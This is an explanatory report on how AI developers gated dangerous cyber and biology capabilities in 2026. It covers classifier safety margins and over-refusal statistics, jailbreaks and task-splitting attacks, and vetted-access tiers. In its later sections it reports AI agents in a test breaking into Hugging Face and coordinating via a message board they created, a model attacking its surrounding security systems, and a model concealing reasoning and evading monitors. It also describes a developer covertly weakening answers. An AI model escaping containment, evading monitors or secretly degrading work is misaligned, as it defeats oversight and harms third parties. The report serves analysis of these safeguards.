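The fallback was automatic in Anthropic's own apps. Developers who connected their software directly to Fable 5 got a refusal with a reason unless they had switched on the fallback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models describes how the cybersecurity filter works. A probe screens all traffic by reading signals inside the model as it processes the text. Anything the probe flags goes to a separate AI model, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. In a test of building attacks on the code inside a web browser, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 steps. A block that late may leave the user with part of the work done.

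The filters were hard but not impossible to get past. An automated attacker, allowed up to 400 exchanges per run, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 under its ordinary safeguards. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute got answers to single harmful questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get a complete attack.

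Before Fable 5, Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5, it blocked almost the whole subject because it thought well-resourced attackers might seek help with dangerous research, and because models had become better at practical scientific work. In one exercise, biologists paired with AI experts used the model to design a defence against an imagined crop disease. Two of the three teams of generalists outscored all three teams that included specialists in plant disease. With only six teams, a random ranking would produce that result one time in five, so the exercise is weak evidence that the model can replace specialist knowledge.

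Anthropic judged that the model did not reach its threshold for helping to develop novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. As with the FDA's limit on Elevidys, the possible harm was serious enough to justify a restriction based on limited evidence, but with so little evidence, it is hard to say when the restriction should end.

### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

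Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The first is prohibited work, which helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware. "High-risk dual use" covers work such as breaking into a network, which professional testers do every day with a client's permission but which can look identical to a crime. "Low-risk dual use" is more often defensive and includes finding flaws that other models can already find. The benign group includes debugging, secure coding and repairing known flaws.

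Anthropic wanted to stop the first two groups, but it set the classifier to also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones. It calls this extra coverage the safety margin. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July, it explained that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin was much larger than in any of Anthropic's earlier launches.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for risk, and requests that deserve a score above 60 are dangerous. A request that deserves a 70 might score only 50 because the classifier makes a mistake or the user has disguised the request. Blocking only requests that score above 60 would let it through. Lowering the threshold to 40 would stop it, but would also block every harmless request that scores between 40 and 60.

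The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour. If that behaviour lies within the margin, the user gets help that Anthropic considers low-risk but still can't reach the dangerous material. At launch, the biology filter was in effect a margin that covered nearly the whole subject.

Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product, acknowledged in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the company accepted the extra false positives in return for an earlier release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the choice, arguing that Anthropic would never have given the public an unrestricted Mythos, so the practical alternative to sending users back to Opus 5% of the time was sending them back every time.

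The same comparison applies in US drug law, which allows heavy conditions only on a drug that would otherwise stay off the market. The argument is strong for a lawyer or an accountant, who gained a better model and seldom triggered the filters. A biologist was no worse off than before but gained little. Mowshowitz's comparison also leaves out the option of waiting weeks or months for a more precise filter.

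### How much legitimate work the filters blocked

In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. This average is a poor measure of how often fallback occurs for the people most affected. If 3% of sessions concerned biology or security and the filters diverted all of them, the share of sessions without fallback could still exceed 95%.

Independent testers found the same unevenness. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. It scored the model twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the model's score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of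 graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

The two GPQA scores also show roughly how much the filters blocked. If they come from the same run, the gap of 37.6 points consists of questions that the filters blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. The filters must therefore have blocked between 37.6% of the test and 44.4%, the share that Fable 5 didn't itself answer correctly. Opus 4.8 must have answered at least about 85% of the blocked questions correctly. The loss was small for a student with the fallback switched on, but far larger for a company whose software treated a refusal as final.

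Switching models may hurt performance more on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended computer work, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, sometimes partway through. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on those the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the safeguards may not account for the whole difference.

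Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many conversations. It promised not to train models on this data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, refused to run its private questions on those terms. Its refusal doesn't appear in any count of fallbacks, since the foundation never sent the requests.

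### The hidden limit on AI research

The June system card disclosed another restriction, on building the most advanced language models. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, quoted the original passage in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The methods included rewriting the user's prompt and steering the model's internal signals. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted a passage in which Anthropic estimated that these methods would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

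Anthropic's stated reason for the restrictions was that Fable 5 could speed up work on powerful AI at other companies without adequate safeguards. Anthropic also had a commercial reason. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models, and the system card describes the new measures in a heading as "competitive use safeguards".

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that objections began within hours of the launch, some from safety researchers who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Lambert, whose complaint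 was narrower, found the visible filters on biology and security frustrating but consistent, and asked why Anthropic didn't openly send AI research requests to a weaker model as well.

By 10 June Anthropic had agreed to make the restriction visible, and its revised system card of 11 June describes an ordinary fallback to Opus. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for hiding it. Users can probe a visible filter by rewording a request until it passes, so the filter has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden filter gives them no such feedback, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", but warned that a visible filter would be easier to work around and that keeping it robust would mean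 more false positives until the classifiers improved.

Concealment thus let Anthropic affect fewer harmless requests, but it made each mistake more harmful. A researcher who sees a fallback notice can try another model or complain, while one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may conclude that a sound idea doesn't work and abandon it. The hidden restriction was more like a pharmacist handing over weaker pills in the usual box than one refusing to dispense isotretinoin, since a patient who is refused a drug knows it.

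It also meant that anyone working on AI who got a poor answer could wonder whether Anthropic had caused it, even if they were outside the 0.03%. Users couldn't report mistakes that were invisible to them, so only Anthropic could have checked its claim of very few false positives. An absence of complaints would have been even weaker evidence than it was with dicamba, where neighbours could at least see the curled leaves.

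The secrecy was also incomplete. Once Anthropic had published the policy, a wealthy competitor could have checked important answers against another company's model. Students and small research groups would have been less able to do so, although Anthropic was not worried about their progress.

### Nineteen days offline

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone. According to Anthropic, officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

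Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Several, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the method reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin and exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

If that is right, people lost access to the model for 19 days because of help they could also have got from competing models. But Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, and matching the results in Amazon's report doesn't by itself show that the method would have failed on harder targets. The government may not have known on 12 June how far the method reached. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, later tested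 the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Even if the government feared the worst, the order did not fit the danger well. It restricted users by nationality, although Americans can also misuse a jailbreak, and the resulting shutdown cut off the model's help with every subject because of a weakness in one. When the FAA found that some Boeing 787 engines might fail on long diversions, it shortened the permitted diversion distance and let the aircraft keep flying. A comparable order would have required Anthropic to send all security questions, or even all programming, to Opus 4.8 until it fixed the filter.

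On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5, the vetted version, for a set of US organisations, even though that version had fewer safeguards. Anthropic already knew who those organisations were, so it could restore their access before everyone else's. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more of programmers' harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic added it despite having argued that the method gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. This outcome is more likely when the safety margin is wide, because people can then break the rules in many more ways without doing anything dangerous, and each one can look like a failure of the safeguard.

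### A draft scale for jailbreaks

The dispute over Amazon's report might have been shorter if Anthropic and the government had agreed beforehand on what counted as a serious jailbreak. In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

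The score depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort and skill they need to turn it into a working attack
- how easily they could find or obtain it

The scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a severe flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been. The Amazon method would be CJS-0, based on Anthropic's evidence.

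Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same behaviour today scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools makes sense, since refusing help that is freely available elsewhere inconveniences users and prevents little harm. But the baseline rises as competing models improve. If several companies release models that can find more dangerous flaws, each can cite the others as evidence that its own jailbreaks add nothing, even though the models together have helped attackers a great deal. A developer that scores its own jailbreaks also has a reason to score them low, and the rule against lowering a score gives little protection if the first score was too low.

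### What Anthropic reopened

After July the restrictions became lighter in two main steps. Each combined greater precision with loosening.

| Date and model | Greater precision | Loosening or tightening | Published evidence on missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July, Fable 5 | None reported | Tighter: an added classifier, with more harmless coding blocked | Over 99% of attempts with one reported method blocked |
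| 7 August, Fable 5 | Retrained to distinguish everyday biology from research | Looser: smaller safety margin for biology | No rate given |
| 1 September, Fable 5.1 | Fewer blocks on defensive coding | Looser: anyone may search source code for flaws | Essentially all of a set of harmful cyber examples flagged |

The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests and mainly helped people with everyday questions. They could now ask Fable 5 to explain a lab result, discuss symptoms or help with a biology course, and health professionals could get more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed closed, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. The update therefore did the least for researchers and drug developers, who had the most to gain from an advanced biology model.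 By then blocked requests went to Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8, so users lost less with each remaining fallback.

Some of that 85% came from better judgement. Anthropic consulted experts inside and outside the company on the new rules. But its diagram of the change also shows the boundary moving through the safety margin, so the classifier now allows requests it used to block only as a precaution. As a result, a harmful request needs less disguise to get through.

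Anthropic gave no rate of missed harmful requests, and the 85% can't show whether greater precision made up for the smaller margin. If one in 10,000 biology requests is malicious, catching all of those rather than none would change the number of fallbacks by at most 0.01% of all biology requests, so almost everything in the figure comes from harmless users. Their complaints suggest that the friction was real. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* describes blocked requests that stopped some sessions in the middle of a task.

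Anthropic published better evidence in September, when it replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model reports that its safeguards blocked significantly fewer tasks than Fable 5's in a sample of real traffic that an AI grader had judged purely defensive. They also flagged essentially every example in a test set of harmful requests. Fewer false positives with no visible rise in misses is consistent with greater precision, although a fixed set of examples is easier to catch than an attacker who keeps trying new approaches.

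The same release loosened the rules so that anyone could use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, the readable form in which programmers write software. The classifiers still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form that users install, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. The classifiers also still blocked requests to write exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack.

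This change can't lower the detection rate, because letting a request through doesn't count as a miss once Anthropic no longer classes it as harmful. In July, Anthropic said it wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify. The September rule, as Anthropic describes it, makes no exception for such flaws in source code.

Tests with the safeguards off suggest that the new boundary was sensible. On open-source software, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 found flaws about equally often, in 78.7% and 79.4% of trials. Opus 5 already let everyone search source code for flaws, so Anthropic probably gave attackers little extra help by loosening the rule to allow this in Fable 5.1. The models differed much more at writing exploits, which Anthropic kept restricted. Given known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 98.0% of trials,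 compared with 52.4% for Opus 5 and, in the June tests, 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

This kind of boundary cannot stop users from dividing a dangerous job into requests that each look legitimate and giving the most dangerous part to a weaker model. Trajectory Labs, an outside company that tests safeguards, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and never got a working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, however, its testers got one by dividing the work this way. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well without Fable 5.1's help. If so, these sessions added little risk, but the same approach would be more dangerous if the pieces required abilities that only the strongest model had.

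### Fable 5.2 and the cost of an old fallback

Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026 with the same subjects restricted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* does not announce any further loosening of the biology or cybersecurity classifiers. Specialists whose work the classifiers block can apply to a verification programme.

Anthropic did change its data retention rules, which in June had required 30 days' retention from every customer. It now plans to let businesses run the safety monitoring on data that stays in their own systems. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no retention. This removes an obstacle for organisations with confidential data, but for those customers it also weakens the safeguard meant to detect attacks spread across many requests.

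Biology questions that trigger the classifiers still go to Opus 5, while blocked security questions go to Opus 4.8, as they did in June. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, which scores 45.5% on a demanding coding test, close to Fable 5.2's 49.1%. Sending blocked security requests to Opus 5.5 would help a programmer whose harmless debugging had triggered the filter. But it would give attackers a much more capable model than Opus 4.8. Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 scores 67.6% on a test of cyberattack skills, compared with 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. As the public models improve, a programmer sent to Opus 4.8 by mistake loses more, even if such mistakes become rarer.

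## Vetted access to the strongest cyber and biology models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible news stories, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to produce spam and disinformation. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

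Anyone could download the version of GPT-2 released at each stage, so OpenAI was restricting the model's size rather than who used it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began restricting who could use models that were good at hacking. They gave vetted users versions with fewer safeguards, while the public got versions with filters like those on Fable 5.

### Project Glasswing

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to only about 50 organisations. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair important software before attackers had a similar model.

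By early June these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, about 200 each on average, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

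Fixing the flaws has been slower. Someone has to confirm each flaw, tell the people who maintain the software, write a repair and get users to install it. Anthropic called this work the new bottleneck in cybersecurity. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But volunteers or nonprofit foundations maintain many other widely used programs, and they may not have enough people to keep up. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it was still discussing with outside groups how to review and repair flaws in such programs on a much larger scale, and it didn't say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

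The backlog of unrepaired flaws weakens the case for restricting access. Restricting the model gave defenders a head start, but an attacker with a similar model can still exploit a flaw that a partner has found but nobody has repaired. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. That may be plenty of time for Mozilla to make its repairs, but too little for a volunteer maintainer with dozens of new reports to check.

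Anthropic also wrote in June that, to its knowledge, no AI developer yet had safeguards strong enough to offer a model like this to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5 with unusually broad filters, so many security professionals needed another way to get access.

### Three tiers for security work

Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the strongest tools. That was far too many to select one by one, so its Cyber Verification Program takes applications. The programme originally offered one level of access to the Opus and Sonnet models, which are less capable than Mythos. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms.

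| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Organisations only, mainly testing firms and in-house attack teams | Organisations authorised to test critical systems |
| Work permitted | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and other attack tools | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
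| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present | None |

A red team attacks an organisation's systems with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most operators of critical infrastructure, and running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access. Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data or devices.

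Applicants for Defense Access must verify their identity and describe their security work. An individual needs a government photo ID, and an organisation also needs its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access requires professional credentials. A testing firm can show an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw. A small firm without either can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and supplies a redacted contract, report or client reference.

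These documents show who the applicant is and whether it does security work, but not whether the owner of a particular system has agreed to a test. That consent is often the only difference between a test and a crime. In-house and government red teams only have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic therefore relies on attestation for the most important condition, as the FDA did with fast-acting fentanyl. It could ask to see signed permission before each job, but that would delay urgent work and expose confidential contracts.

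Organisations also attest to their own security, because a criminal can steal an honest user's account. Red Team Access requires background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections and logins that resist phishing. Anthropic's software enforces some rules. In its developer console, an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Defense Access has lighter requirements, but from 15 December 2026 its users will also need phishing-resistant logins and will no longer be able to use long-lived API keys, the passwords that let software connect to the model.

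Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and people review some of what its automated systems flag. But organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos can join without agreeing to it, even though they get less restricted access than the public.

Under the launch version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic may refuse applicants whose main business has little to do with cyber defence or whose identity it cannot confirm. It also considers whether local law could force an applicant to hand over its access, and whether someone might divert the model to other uses. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to block some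 approved users' legitimate work.

The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier without needing fresh approval for current models.

### A separate route for biologists

Approval for security work doesn't lift Anthropic's biology filters. Biologists have a separate route, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which has developed more slowly. In late August Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models for life sciences research and had enrolled the first participants. It didn't say how many or how it had chosen them. Other researchers in biology and chemistry still had to use Opus models, even as the company offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists.

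Fable remains unavailable for professional biology, and Anthropic has promised vetted access for this work. A biologist who studies viruses therefore depends on that access much more than a programmer depends on the cyber tiers, since anyone can use the public models to review and repair code.

Vetting may also have to be stricter in biology than in cybersecurity. Software companies can often fix a flaw within days or weeks, so giving defenders early access can remove some of the danger before attackers catch up. A vaccine against a new pathogen takes far longer to develop, test and distribute. If one malicious person passed the checks, a head start for honest researchers would do little to prevent the harm that person could cause.

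### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI began its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company admitted that earlier restrictions had obstructed good-faith security work. It proposed to check users' identity and trustworthiness, and committed $10 million in credits to defenders.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three levels of access that existed by May. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration attack for a publicly known flaw. With Trusted Access, it wrote the demonstration but wouldn't run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to be more permissive, did both. OpenAI offered that version only as a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure.

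OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June but, at the Trump administration's request, offered it only to customers the administration had approved, about 20 at first. According to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), OpenAI hadn't named any of these customers. It expected to release the model more widely within weeks. By August, Sol was available with ordinary safeguards.

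That month OpenAI reorganised vetted access under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and perform better at some specialised tasks. From September, individual members had to use hardware security keys, small devices that confirm a login.

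### How much the lower tier gained

OpenAI tested the difference with requests for advanced work, such as combining several exploits into one attack or getting around a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them, compared with 1.5% for the standard version of Sol and 2.0% for Sol with Daybreak Blue. Blue therefore unlocked about 0.5% of the requests that the standard version refused, and Red unlocked about 95%.

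Blue made so little difference because it removed the filters around the model but not the refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model. A researcher could pass the identity check and still get almost the same refusals on advanced work. This drawback of tiered access is easy to miss, because the number of approved users would overstate how much access the programme gives.

The test's 1.5% figure covers only advanced requests, most of which OpenAI wanted to keep from the public. OpenAI recommended Blue for code review, malware analysis and incident response, but the announcement gives no completion rates for that work, so the test doesn't show that Blue was useless.

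Even the less restricted models refused some requests from vetted users. GPT-5.5-Cyber had completed only 57.3% of the same requests, and security researchers had complained about the refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

At 95%, the model itself stops very little. If an attacker gets a Red account, OpenAI has to rely on monitoring to catch the misuse, so the checks before approval matter much more than they do for Blue. The permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, also isn't always better at the job. It did worse than Sol in a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed partly to its shorter reports.

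### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI gave this rating for the first time, to GPT-6 Astra. In tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer.

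OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Filters around the model could still catch some of the requests that Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI loosens the safeguards for some users and applies broader refusals to accounts it considers higher-risk.

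OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers and planned to extend access to Daybreak Blue later. The company expected more friction than it ultimately wanted, including interruptions to long tasks unrelated to security. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, it acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

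The promised extension to Blue has been partial. OpenAI gave these terms after it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November:

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
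| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Individuals can't apply for Red, so an independent researcher with Blue normally gets no more help from Astra than an unverified user does. Anthropic's lowest tier formally offers more access, because it includes Mythos and accepts individuals. How much more it offers in practice depends on how often the remaining safeguards block approved work, and Anthropic gives no figure for that.

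Daybreak is off by default, even for approved users, who have to switch it on in OpenAI's coding tool before making a request. This keeps the strict safeguards in place for the rest of a security worker's day, when they don't need the permissive version and a mistake or stolen session could expose it.

### A leak on the first day

Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, reports that a handful of people in a private online chat got in through the environment of one of Anthropic's suppliers, and that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly used the model continuously since that day, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story later in April. Anthropic said it was investigating.

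David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen. He said that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access, and that each additional person made a leak more likely. For example, if each person had a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of a leak would be about 4% for a group of 40 people and about 95% for a group of 3,000.

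But a shorter list of partners wouldn't have prevented this leak, because the outsiders got in through one of Anthropic's suppliers. Vetting customers doesn't prevent leaks through the developer's own staff, contractors or computer systems. The later limits of 75 and 25 users per organisation reduce the number of people who could leak access, but 100 organisations at the higher limit would still have 7,500 approved users.

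Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but he offered no evidence beyond the ease of this leak. The incident shows that leaks can happen quickly, but it doesn't show how often they happen or how much harm they cause. In the worked example at the start, the gate did better than the looser filter only when verified accounts sent less than about 26% of malicious requests. Anthropic and OpenAI have described their entry requirements in detail, but they haven't said what share of malicious requests comes from verified accounts in their own programmes or how many members they have removed for misuse.

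### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test measured how well OpenAI's models could turn known flaws into working attacks. Axios reports, citing two OpenAI employees, that the agents had created a message board where they shared information about flaws that helped them get in.

Limits on customers could not have prevented this, because OpenAI was running the models itself. It had also turned off its production safeguards for the test. OpenAI later tested those safeguards against the incident and concluded they would have stopped it. Even if that is right, a developer has to turn off some safeguards to find out what a model can do, so it needs other barriers during the test, such as computers that can't connect to the outside world.

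OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It restarted the last of the large paused runs on 28 August. It also built a test to see whether models given a very hard task would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

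Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers instructed it to. A model that behaves better in tests may therefore be harder to catch when it misbehaves.

Vetted customers can face the same danger. An honest security firm with Daybreak Red gives a capable agent a difficult target and fewer safeguards, much as OpenAI did in its evaluation. Identity checks protect against a malicious user but not against an agent that strays from the user's instructions. OpenAI acknowledged both risks in August and urged customers to run agents in isolated environments and use automatic review of risky actions, but it did not require that review. Anthropic's requirement that red teams limit outgoing network connections could also help by restricting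 which systems an agent can reach and attack.

### Who gets in, and who decides

Large organisations can meet the requirements most easily. To qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access, an in-house team needs proof of a security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. A small water utility is unlikely to have either. If it hires an outside tester, that firm has to join Red Team Access and then get separate approval to work for clients. Yet Lindner expects smaller companies to suffer most as AI makes attacks more complex.

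Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, a product that gives customers the results of Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. It scans their code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but users can't ask it to write an exploit. Other security companies are building Mythos into similar tools, and OpenAI lets companies such as Cisco and CrowdStrike do the same with its models. These products combine gated access with narrowing, because the customer can use a powerful model for only one task.

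This could protect many organisations that would never pass the vetting. But Claude Security requires an Enterprise subscription and access to the code, and a water utility often can't see the code of the software it buys. The product also depends on customers scanning only code they own, since a list of flaws in someone else's program would help an attacker. Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits to groups that help secure open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse. Credits can pay for scans and draft fixes, but maintainers still have to find time to check them.

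Foreign defenders face a further obstacle, because the top tier requires a review involving the US government and Anthropic considers the laws of the applicant's country at every tier. OpenAI bars members from helping organisations under sanctions. A hospital in an excluded country may face the same attackers as one in Ohio but lack access to the same tools. It still benefits somewhat, because Mozilla's repairs protect Firefox users everywhere, but software used only in that country may never be scanned. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations abroad eligible.

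The restrictions on hostile or heavily controlled environments are still reasonable. If a government could force a company to hand over its account, checking the company's employees would offer little protection. A more precise rule would consider how the applicant connects to the model and who controls its systems, instead of excluding a whole country. Those details would take longer to check, and an applicant could conceal a government's influence.

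Anthropic and OpenAI choose who gets access, but they also sell security products, and some applicants may compete with them or their partners. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI bases its decisions partly on an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which probably favours companies with many customers. OpenAI says that buying its products doesn't guarantee approval, but outsiders have no list of decisions they could check for favouritism.

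Government involvement could counter those commercial interests, but it brings political interests of its own. The administration approved the first 20 or so customers for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the public didn't know who they were and so couldn't judge the choices. OpenAI objected that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". An executive order that June described federal review of advanced models, for up to 30 days before release, as voluntary, but the administration had not yet fully worked out the process.

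Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, had already criticised the government that month for the shutdown of Fable 5, arguing that other public models posed the same risks. The administration was also in open conflict with Anthropic over the military use of AI, so applicants had reason to worry that officials might not judge the company's programme on security alone. The FDA, by contrast, must publish its reasons for each heavy condition it places on a drug. A similar duty for AI access rules would let excluded defenders challenge the rules without individual applicants' names being disclosed.

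## Asking a person: hospital drug alerts and coding agents' permission requests

Anthropic and OpenAI vet a security worker once, whereas human escalation requires a person to decide every doubtful case. Doctors have worked this way for more than two decades with prescribing software, which warns them if the patient has a recorded allergy to a new drug or already takes one that could interact with it. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert.

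### How often doctors override alerts

Doctors override most drug alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. For drug interaction alerts alone, the average override rate was 79.8% in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) and 90% in *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024).

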